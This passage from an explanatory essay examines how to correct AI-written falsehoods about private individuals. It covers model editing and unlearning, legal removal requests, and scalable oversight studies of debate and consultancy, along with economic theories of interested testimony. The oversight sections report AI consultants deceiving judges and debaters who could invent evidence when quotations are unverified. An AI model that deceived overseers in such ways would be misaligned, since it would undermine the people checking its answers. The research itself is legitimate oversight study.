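Changing the sources works best when a web page is wrong. In the Munich case, the law firm's article was about other businesses, so removing it might have deprived readers of a useful warning. Google's replacement overview avoided that problem by distinguishing the companies, but it still mentioned a dubious firm to everyone who asked about the publisher.

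A developer can try to correct an error by editing the model itself. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method called ROME, which finds where a model seems to store a fact and changes the numbers there. It can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But correcting one fact can affect others. If an edit corrects the name of a woman's father, the model should also change its answers about her grandparents and siblings. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models often failed to make such changes, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Those models were far weaker than today's, but the result suggests that a developer should try supplying a correct source before editing a model.

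Developers can retrain a model without a false document it learned from. They can also train a model to forget something, a technique called unlearning, but the information may survive. In a 2024 study by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, models trained to forget material while staying useful for other tasks retained 21% of it on average. After the researchers compressed the models, a common way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

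All of this assumes that there is something to remove. The false story about Holmen probably didn't come from any document, because a model can combine a real name with the usual content of crime reports. Deleting data about him would not reliably prevent that, and might leave the model with even less information about him. For someone with no public profile, it may be better to train the model to answer "I don't know". This would protect people who have not complained, but it would also prevent some correct answers.

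Whichever method the developer chooses, it should test the result with many differently worded questions and repeat the test when it releases a new model. Starbuck's complaints began with Bard and continued after Google merged Bard into Gemini.

### Objections to removal on request

Dishonest people also want statements about themselves removed. If Google deleted every overview that a company complained about, a real swindler could get an accurate one removed through the same online form that the Munich publishers used. PPC Land notes that German businesses have systematically used another EU law, the Digital Services Act, to get critical reviews taken down.

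The penalties could encourage developers to remove too much. A developer risks a lawsuit or a fine by keeping a disputed statement but rarely risks anything by deleting a true one, because the readers it would have helped do not know it is missing. Blocking the person's name is the easiest response and removes the most true information.

The Munich court limited this danger by banning particular statements rather than the whole topic. It granted eight of the main company's ten requests. One of the two it refused concerned the claim that the company sold subscriptions in a dubious way. The claim appeared in neither overview. Readers might draw that conclusion, but the court held that free speech prevented it from banning an opinion they might form.

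The court was less convincing on the overview's own opinions. It gave them less protection because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's convictions, and it treated the feature mainly as part of Google's business. This overlooks readers, who may benefit from a blunt warning about a bad company no matter who or what wrote it. The court's stronger reason was that the opinions rested on a false connection to other firms.

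European law also has some protection against abuse. Under the GDPR, an organisation can refuse a manifestly unfounded request, and the right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression. In a 2022 case about ordinary search results, the Court of Justice held that Google must remove a link if the person requesting removal provides evidence that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate, but that Google doesn't have to investigate the facts. The evidence requirement filters out unsupported denials, but it could be hard on someone whose only evidence is her own memory.

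The free-speech objection is weakest when the statement is a fabrication, because removing it doesn't suppress anything a witness, journalist or customer said. The developer can check what the statement was based on before deciding whether to believe the subject. If Lindqvist objects to both the fraud conviction and the $400 fine from 2019, an employee can find the fine in the city's records and leave it in. No court has a record of the conviction, so the developer should remove it, even if she was not entirely honest about the fine.

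## Oversight experiments in which the judge lacks the facts

A Google employee who doubts an AI overview can open the pages it links to. In some AI oversight experiments, judges must choose between two answers when only the people or AI systems arguing for those answers can see the evidence. Judges reached 84% and 88% accuracy in two of the best-known studies, but the debaters in both had read the story that contained the answer. No published experiment appears to have tested debate about a fact that neither debater knows, such as whether Rosa Lindqvist made her father a promise.

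### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, systems trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

In *consultancy*, the usual comparison, one expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The experimenter makes the expert defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. This setup imitates the worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones.

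A chatbot normally chooses its own answer, so some experiments use "open" versions of both protocols:

| Protocol | Speakers | Who chooses the answer each speaker defends |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two | The experimenter |
| Open debate | Two | One speaker chooses, and the other must oppose |
| Consultancy | One | The experimenter |
| Open consultancy | One | The speaker |

In the hidden-passage experiments, the speakers could read a text that the judge could not. The judge saw the question, two possible answers, the arguments and whatever quotations the speakers chose to reveal.

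### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. A debate went like this:

1. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only a question about the story and two answers, one of them right.
2. Each debater defended one answer. A turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were real.
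3. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or continued, at a small cost in points. The judge could also question the debaters.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best possible score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

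Consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent who had read the same story could have quoted that evidence to the judge.

When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than the humans and defended wrong answers badly, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose them.

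Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by generating several versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. They tested both human judges and AI judges:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Extra rounds of debate did not help, and neither did letting human judges ask questions.

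Much of the success depended on quotations. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and judges were told to trust only those. When Khan and colleagues varied what the debaters could submit, AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Free argument helped the debater with the wrong answer, and quotations reduced this effect. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, that debater could invent a different version of the story and the judge could not detect it.

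*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with AI systems as both speakers and judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the speakers had an article that the judge could not see, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with no help, but judges did better still when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

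These results suggest that debate helped mainly by showing the judge passages from the article. A publisher that has a recording of Lindqvist's interview would do better to give the judge the relevant part than to have two models argue about it.

In open consultancy, the protocol closest to ordinary chatbot use, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. In open debate, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

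### Newer debates with nothing hidden

Many researchers now avoid experiments that hide a passage from the judge, because they expect future AI systems to reason better than their supervisors, not just to know more. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls missing information a poor proxy for missing capability. That criticism is fair if the aim is to supervise a brilliant mathematician, but for claims about private lives, the whole difficulty is that the judge lacks information. The field has been moving away from studying that problem.

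Newer results are mixed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked with a model that argued for either a true or a false answer. When they began with little confidence, arguments for the false answer persuaded them as well as arguments for the true one. Arguments for the false answer were less persuasive to people already confident of the truth. A subscriber reading about a stranger's promise to her father starts without that confidence.

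Debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge tested.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

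This is weaker evidence for debate than the paper's title suggests. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates, and with a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also began below 50%, so its members could have improved just by guessing again. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance.

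Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The critic helped in three, reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

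In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did less of its own checking after the critic responded, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence instead of a claim to test. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic with no more knowledge than the judge has little to add.

### What the human judges already knew

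In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people chatting with a model outscored both the model and people working alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the experiment's transcripts to find out why.

On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they sent none. A later replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

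A made-up example shows how much this simple strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, scoring about 57%. Suppose the model gets 34 of those 43 right and 32 of the other 57, scoring 66%. If she answers the 43 herself and copies the model on the rest, she will score 75% without evaluating any arguments. Bowman and colleagues reported these same three scores. If a better model got all 43 of her questions right, her answers would no longer raise the score above the model's own.

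The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people may send more messages on hard questions, which they get wrong more often anyway. The pattern also did not appear in the story questions, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand. So prior knowledge probably explains some but not all of the original success.

Knowing things a model doesn't is an unreliable basis for supervising it on exam questions, because newer models will know more. Lindqvist would keep her advantage over newer models, because she has access to information they don't.

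### Two attempts to help people catch a model's mistakes

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. They chose questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. The model answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so participants could reach the same accuracy by copying its answers.

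*Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, describes the preliminary experiment, in which 192 participants each answered four two-option questions. They gave a first answer, chatted with the model and then answered again. Half of them also read an argument for each option before the chat. The researchers taught everyone the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as asking about each option separately.

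| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the chat | 55% |
| Participants after the chat | 69% |
| Participants after two opposing arguments and the chat | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Chatting helped people, but not enough to beat the model. The group that saw no opposing arguments did significantly worse than the model alone. The opposing arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but they helped when the model was wrong.

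The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks:

1. The participant estimated the probability that each of the two answers was right.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate.
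3. The participant spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, meant to help them test its answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the other half. Participants with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse in the first wave, and there was no such difference in the second.

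The suggestions were not very good. Experts reviewed them for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants may also have spent their time working through the list instead of thinking about the question.

Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant concluded that GPT-4 was right after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That inference is risky in law or medicine, where an amateur can easily miss the relevant page, and riskier for private facts, which usually aren't published at all.

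Recchia and colleagues point out that they tested two simple methods on questions with two options, and their results provide little evidence about longer debates or expert judges. The models were also from 2023. But the researchers knew of no experiment in which human judges using any oversight method had outperformed people who simply saw a leading model's choice of answer.

### A fact that neither debater knows

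Suppose two models debate whether Lindqvist promised her late father to keep the shop open. Neither has spoken to her, and nothing they have read mentions a promise. Each can write a moving, detailed argument, but would write the same one whether or not she had made the promise. Reading the debate should therefore not change how likely a judge thinks the promise is. Extra rounds and better debaters do not help, because the arguments still depend only on the information the models have.

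Debaters will often know something relevant, and a debate can convey it to the judge and help the judge make sense of it, but it cannot add to what the debaters know. For example, a neighbour might have told one of them about the promise. Suppose promises like this are real half of the time, and the neighbour is right about them 70% of the time. If the debaters have no other evidence, even a perfect judge who hears the whole debate will be right only 70% of the time.

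This follows from probability and does not need an experiment, but the evidence on how real judges would react is only indirect. Khan's AI judges did worse when debaters could add arguments to their quotations, and people with little confidence found true and false arguments equally persuasive. Both results suggest that a debate about Lindqvist's promise could make a judge more confident but no more accurate. To test this directly, researchers could ask volunteers for facts about themselves that appear in no record, and have models debate those facts before a judge.

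### What debaters can still contribute

A debater who doesn't know the answer could still notice that the story contradicts itself. If an obituary shows that Lindqvist's father died in 2009, two years before she registered the shop, the claim that she promised him she would keep it open needs explaining. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave the right answer 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

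This method works best on careless fabrications, because a model can easily invent a promise that fits every date on record. Honest people also contradict themselves, as the San Jose shopkeeper may have done when describing the robbery, so an inconsistency does not prove the main claim false.

A debater could also show that a claim has no source. It could ask its opponent for the interview in which Lindqvist mentioned the promise, and software could check the recording the way it checked quotations from the science-fiction stories. If the opponent can't provide one, the judge still doesn't know whether the promise was real, but the publisher has a good reason to leave the claim out.

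Suppose a newsletter makes 100 claims about people's private lives, and 30 of them have no source. Of those 30, 20 are false and 10 happen to be true. A good critic could find all 30 without learning anything about the people described, and cutting them would greatly improve the newsletter. But the editor would also remove 10 true claims, and only those people could say which ones to put back.

Debaters could also work out whom to ask. Jiang and colleagues developed a protocol in which two models try to settle their disagreement together, and either may change its position instead of defending a fixed one. At each turn they look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with standard debate.

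For the newsletter, the two models might agree that everything depends on whether Lindqvist gave an interview. She can answer that easily, and as the shop owner in Cody showed, it is a better question than whether a quotation sounds like her. The models would have narrowed a vague dispute to a question that a short phone call could settle, but someone would still have to call her.

The models can agree on a wrong answer, a risk that Jiang and colleagues recognise, although they assume that both models reason reliably and follow instructions. Two models trained on similar human-interest stories, for example, might both rate the promise as plausible. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions auditable, describes debate as a search procedure that can expose assumptions and reduce overclaiming but cannot certify truth alone. It requires even a unanimous verdict to pass a separate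 check.

### Questioning one model as an interactive proof

Most people who doubt a chatbot's answer question that chatbot and do not set up a debate. Zhang and colleagues, whose example of a conference schedule appeared at the start, analyse this situation as an *interactive proof*, a procedure in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. They prove two things:

- Whatever the model says, the probability that the person ever accepts a false claim stays below a limit chosen in advance.
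- The person will accept a true claim with at least a certain probability. To find it, multiply together, for every round, the chance that the model answers adequately and the person carries out the check correctly. The person must also have enough rounds to reach the required amount of evidence.

One of their examples is multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers). A person can test the model's result by multiplying each side of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the answers. If the person makes no mistakes, a wrong result will pass one such test at most half of the time, and five at most about 3% of the time.

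More rounds of testing give better protection against false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a true claim passes each round 98% of the time, it will pass all five rounds of a five-round test about 90% of the time, but all 20 rounds of a 20-round test only about 67% of the time.

The proofs assume that the claim is definitely true or false, that the person can carry out the checks, and that someone can supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. The simulations used a second model in place of the person, so they do not show whether people meet these conditions.

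No question to the model about Lindqvist's promise would count as evidence under these rules, so the person would run out of rounds and the protocol would reject the claim. This would keep the promise out of the newsletter whether it was true or false.

Asking Lindqvist could count as a check if someone knew how often people confirm false statements about themselves. Suppose they confirm 20% of false statements and all true ones. A "yes" from her would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by five. A second "yes" would add very little, because someone who has confirmed a flattering falsehood once will probably do it again. The proof allows for this by requiring its limit on false passes to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. But nobody has measured the actual rate, and it would surely vary with the person, the claim and the wording of the question.

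### Answers with a signature

In the other theoretical paper, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether someone can verify a conclusion that depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test, without seeing the confidential information behind it. Computer scientists call such a source an *oracle*. They call a check *zero knowledge* if it reveals nothing except that the conclusion is correct.

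In the main example, an AI system drafts a report saying that an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that a doctor's judgment of the medical records supports the report, but has no right to read those records.

Their first theorem proves that this is impossible in general, even if the employer can spend much longer on the check than the original assessment took. They explain why with the example of a drug company that claims to have a molecule that passes a set of tests. A prospective partner who wants to repeat a test must submit the molecule, and so must know its structure. But if the partner never repeats a test, the company can make up the results.

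Debate doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters have the medical records, the dishonest one can show them to the employer, and if only the honest debater has them, the theorem still applies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that a debate can reach the right verdict through accurate statements and still convey other information that nobody has controlled.

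The theorem shows that some checks must reveal the secret, but not that all must. Its proof uses an oracle that answers at random, which doctors do not do.

The second theorem shows that digital signatures can solve this problem. The doctor signs each answer together with its question, using a key that only the doctor holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The AI system can then prove to the employer that it has medical records and signed answers that support the report, without revealing either. The employer can check this proof quickly, without contacting the doctor.

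The proof of the second theorem relies on a standard cryptographic assumption that certain functions, called hash functions, are practically impossible to break. It also assumes that the doctor signs only genuine answers and keeps the key secret. Chiesa and colleagues present this approach as an alternative to debate, which requires at least one honest debater.

### Whether the person described could sign

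The theory allows a person to be the oracle, so Lindqvist could sign answers about herself. A publisher could send her the question "Did you promise your father that you would keep the shop open?" and she could sign the question and her reply together. As far as published work shows, nobody has tried this with the subjects of AI-written text, but it would prevent some of the failures described earlier.

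*Rolling Stone* reported that a friend had refused to be interviewed when he had not, and Claas Relotius forged an email to show that he had met a source. Neither could have produced a valid signature from the person concerned. The signature also covers the question, so a publisher could not ask Lindqvist whether she had ever wanted employees and then present her "yes" as approval of an exact quotation.

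The zero-knowledge method could also protect her privacy. To confirm that the shop nearly closed in 2020, she might have to answer questions about debts she does not want in print. The publisher could prove to readers that her signed answers support the newsletter's sentence, without showing them the answers.

The theorem would not make Lindqvist's answers true. In this theory the oracle's answer is correct by definition, much as a doctor's judgment settles whether the employee is fit for work. That is reasonable for a claim about what the doctor thinks, but Lindqvist may misremember or lie about what happened in 2020, and her signature would still be valid.

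The publisher would also have to know that the key is Lindqvist's. Relotius could have made keys for his invented sources as easily as he made accounts for them. A bank, government office or other independent party that has seen Lindqvist's identity documents would need to confirm that the key is hers.

The theory assumes that an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people can change their answers. On the day the article about her appeared, Norma, the Tea Party leader, would have signed a statement that it was accurate. A week later, she would have refused. Signed answers should therefore be dated, and the publisher would need a way for people to withdraw them.

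## What to do when the person who knows has a stake in the answer

A signature from Rosa Lindqvist would prove that she answered, but she might still have a reason to lie. She would probably deny cheating a supplier whether or not she had done it, but she gains nothing by lying about the year she opened her shop. A publisher should therefore give her objection less weight when she would have a reason to deny the claim even if it were true.

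An objection to a damaging claim can be much weaker evidence of an error than an objection to a neutral one. Suppose a publisher asks people to check 1,000 damaging claims about themselves, of which 200 are false. They object to 90% of the false claims, but also to 60% of the true ones. That makes 180 justified objections and 480 unjustified ones, so only 27% of the disputed claims are false. Now suppose the claims are neutral details, and people object to only 2% of the true ones. There are still 180 justified objections but only 16 unjustified ones, so 92% of the disputed claims are false.

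The table adds a flattering claim, again with invented rates:

| Claim about Lindqvist | Objects if false | Objects if true | Chance it is false after an objection | Chance it is false if she doesn't object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cheated a supplier | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| She opened in 2011 | 90% | 2% | 92% | 2% |
| She gave free tools to a school | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |

If the person described lets the flattering claim pass, the publisher learns little, because the chance that it is false falls only from 20% to 17%. The publisher should usually believe her if she objects, because she is giving up praise.

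Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI-written text. Some consumers dispute debts they owe, and San Jose reporters rejected more than half of the factual errors that sources reported, but neither finding gives a rate that a publisher could use.

A weak objection is also no reason to print a damaging claim. A publisher that would leave out an accusation with a 20% chance of being false should certainly leave it out at 27%. If Lindqvist has a receipt, she can do much more than deny the accusation.

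### When the subject can prove the fact

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied people who can hide a fact but cannot lie about it. They found that staying silent can hurt such people when the listener is sceptical. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* gives the example of a salesman whose customers assume that anything he leaves out would count against his product.

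Suppose five shops made profits of $0, $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 in 2020. A newsletter asks each owner for the shop's accounts. Readers know the five figures but not which shop made which, and every owner wants to look successful. If nobody replied, readers would assume the average, $20,000, for every shop. But the owners won't all stay silent:

1. The owners who made $30,000 and $40,000 send their accounts, because the average makes them look worse than they are.
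2. The average for the other three is now $10,000, so the owner who made $20,000 sends hers.
3. The average for the last two is $5,000, so the owner who made $10,000 does the same.
4. Readers can work out that the one silent owner made nothing.

This depends on readers knowing that every owner has accounts to show. Suppose instead that there are many shops, spread evenly over the same five figures, and half of the owners at each level have lost their accounts. Owners who made $0 or $10,000 can stay silent and pass for owners who lost theirs. Readers who understand this will estimate that silent shops made about $15,700 on average, so staying silent hurts an owner much less.

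Lindqvist might also refuse because her accounts show what she pays her staff, or not reply because the request went to an old address. A publisher should not treat either as an admission unless it has ruled out such reasons. The method can't verify the promise to her father, since she has no document that would prove it.

### When two people want opposite things

A reader may not be sceptical enough to see through someone who shows only favourable evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between people with a stake in the answer does not generally protect such a reader, though it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

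Suppose Lindqvist bought $5,000 worth of pipe in 2020 and paid for only $3,000 of it. The supplier wants the reader to think she owed a lot, and she wants the reader to think she owed little. The reader just adds up the documents they produce. The supplier's invoices put her debt at $5,000, and her receipts then bring it down to $2,000. If the reader's figure were too high, Lindqvist would have a reason to find another receipt, and if it were too low, the supplier would have a reason to find another invoice. The figure therefore settles at $2,000 even if the reader never thinks about either person's motives.

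Asking ten of Lindqvist's friends would not have the same effect, because they would all want to help her. The supplier also has to hear about the claim, and both sides need documents they can't easily forge. AI debate relies on a similar conflict, and in the hidden-story experiments the debaters could prove that their quotations were genuine. But many private claims have no opponent. For example, no one is likely to gain by showing that Lindqvist made no promise to her father.

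### When nobody can prove anything

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that a speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker who wants to shift the listener's belief can still convey which range the truth lies in, but nothing more precise.

Suppose the shop lost between $0 and $100,000 in 2020, with every amount equally likely. Lindqvist wants readers to believe that the loss was $10,000 smaller than it was, and they know this. If they took her exact figure at face value, she would subtract $10,000. They would learn to add it back, and she would then subtract more, so they can't rely on an exact figure from her.

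She can, however, credibly say whether the loss was below or above $70,000. Readers who hear "below" will guess the middle of that range, $35,000, and readers who hear "above" will guess $85,000. She chooses whichever guess is closer to what she wants them to believe:

| True loss | What she wants readers to believe | How far off "below" leaves them | How far off "above" leaves them | What she says |
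|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | Below |
| $70,000 | $60,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | Either |
| $90,000 | $80,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | Above |

She tells the truth in each case because the false answer would mislead readers by more than she wants. If she wanted to shift their belief by only $2,000, she could credibly report one of as many as five ranges. If she wanted to shift it by $25,000 or more, nothing she said would help them. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that talk can be more informative when the speaker and listener want similar things. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) fixed mistakes in the proof that such ranges exist, but the theorem did not change.

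According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people can tell each other everything if their interests are identical, but can convey nothing by talk alone if their interests are completely opposed. An accusation of cheating puts the accuser and the accused close to complete opposition. If both the guilty and the innocent always deny cheating, a denial carries no information.

Real people are less calculating than this. Some dislike lying, and others fear being caught. The economist Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes provable facts and cheap talk as two extremes with many cases in between. The opening calculation described one of these cases, since people in it let 40% of true damaging claims stand.

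### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

A publisher could try to outweigh a person's motive to lie by paying for honest answers, but it would normally need to know the truth to decide whom to pay. Economists and psychologists have found ways to decide without knowing the truth, by comparing one person's answer with other people's.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) propose *peer prediction* in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. This method pays people according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Suppose half the shops in a town are good and half are bad. Customers enjoy 80% of visits to a good shop and 20% of visits to a bad one. A customer who enjoyed her visit should then estimate a 68% chance that another customer of the same shop enjoyed theirs. After a bad visit, she should estimate 32%.

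The system knows these figures, so she only has to say whether her visit was good. It turns her report into a prediction, *p*, and compares that with another customer's report, which counts as 1 for good and 0 for bad:

payment = $10 × (1 − (other report − *p*)²)

If the other customer is honest, someone who enjoyed her visit earns $7.82 on average for saying so and $6.53 for lying. But if customers agreed to call every visit good, each would earn $8.98, more than they get for being honest. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* explains that such agreements can sustain themselves, and suggests including one participant whom everyone knows to be scrupulously honest. That may work in a small group, but in a large one the system would rarely compare anyone with that participant.

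Peer prediction requires advance knowledge of how one person's experience relates to another's. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes that requirement by asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) repeats an example in which ten people choose between two paintings. Seven prefer painting A and three prefer B. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. If the ten had predicted, on average, that only two would choose B, then choosing B would earn log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, and choosing A would earn log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. People can also earn points for accurate predictions.

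The scoring encourages honesty because people tend to think their own tastes are more common than others think they are. Someone who prefers B will expect the group to underestimate B's popularity, so she will expect an honest answer to score well, even if she knows that most people prefer A.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognised items such as brand names, some of which the researchers had invented. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. The researchers could detect the false claims only because they had invented those items.

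Peer prediction can't help with the promise to Lindqvist's father, because nobody else has related information to compare with her answer. Her accountant would know whether the shop nearly closed, but the two of them could agree on a story before answering.

The truth serum needs many people who can answer the same question. Researchers could ask 500 shopkeepers whether they had ever promised a parent to keep a business going, because those who had would probably expect more of the others to say yes than those who hadn't. But the payment would have to be worth more to Lindqvist than a touching story in the newsletter. And researchers would have no group to ask whether she said "I never wanted to be anybody's boss" in a particular interview.

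### What Wikipedia accepts from its subjects

Wikipedia's volunteer editors often hear from people who object to what an article says about them, and the rules they follow depend partly on what the person stands to gain. Under the policy on biographies of living persons, as it stood in May 2024, editors must immediately remove contentious claims with poor or missing sources, whether flattering or damaging. The subject does not have to prove them false. If several reliable publications report an allegation against a public figure, it can stay, but the article should also report any denial.

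People can also be sources on themselves if they have published the information, for example on their own website. The policy sets five conditions:

- The material is not unduly self-serving.
- It makes no claims about other people.
- It makes no claims about events not directly related to the subject.
- There is no reasonable doubt that the subject wrote it.
- The article does not rely mainly on such material.

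Applied to Lindqvist's website, the conditions would have these results:

| Statement on her website | Could an editor cite it? |
|---|---|
| "I opened the shop in 2011" | Yes |
| "We have the best prices in the city" | No, it is self-serving |
| "My supplier sent faulty pipe and then lied about it" | No, it accuses someone else |
| "I promised my father I would keep going" | Perhaps, though it also concerns her father |

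The conditions allow many of the neutral details that people have little reason to invent. They are cruder than the calculation because they also exclude some true statements that are self-serving, but volunteers can apply them without estimating how often shopkeepers lie.

Other rules put readers' ability to check a source, or the subject's privacy, ahead of completeness. Editors can't use a court record or similar public document to support a claim about a living person, so a city record alone would not justify including Lindqvist's $400 fine. If reliable sources disagree on a person's year of birth, the article must list every year they give. If the person objects to their full date of birth appearing, editors should give only the year.

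### Philip Roth and *The Human Stain*

In 2012 the American novelist Philip Roth tried to correct Wikipedia's article about his novel *The Human Stain*. The book is about Coleman Silk, a professor who has hidden his black ancestry. His troubles begin when he asks whether two absent students are "spooks", a word for ghosts that was also a slur for black people. Several reviewers compared Silk with Anatole Broyard, a *New York Times* critic who had passed as white.

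The ed17 (2012), in *Author criticizes Wikipedia article*, reconstructed the dispute from the article's editing history for the Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write. Together with Roth's own account, it gives this sequence:

1. In late August an anonymous editor, who claimed to be Roth's biographer, removed a paragraph. It reported a critic's view that Broyard must have partly inspired the novel, and also Roth's denial.
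2. Another editor restored the paragraph within a minute and asked, "Can you verify that?"
3. Nineteen minutes later the anonymous editor deleted it again, saying that Roth had requested this.
4. Over the next two hours or so, a third editor rewrote the passage. It now reported that several critics had seen parallels with Broyard, and that Roth said he had learned of Broyard's ancestry only after starting the book.
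5. On 25 August an administrator told Roth's representative that an author is the greatest authority on their own work, "but we require secondary sources". The reply appears in Roth's *An Open Letter to Wikipedia*.
6. On 7 September *The New Yorker* published that letter on its website. By the afternoon, Wikipedia's article included Roth's comments, according to the Associated Press (2012).

In the letter, Roth wrote that the novel came from something that had happened to his friend Melvin Tumin, a sociologist at Princeton. In 1985 Tumin had asked his class the same question about two missing students, and spent months defending himself against a charge of hate speech.

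Wikipedia had good reasons not to delete the passage, even though the administrator's reply sounds absurd. The passage said that critics had made the comparison, which anyone could confirm by reading their reviews, and it already included Roth's denial. Editors had no way to know whether the anonymous person was his biographer. Roth also appears not to have publicly named Tumin before the letter, so no editor could have found that explanation in print. ABC News' *Philip Roth's Complaint* (2012) describes the amended article, which gave Roth's version and kept the critics' comparison.

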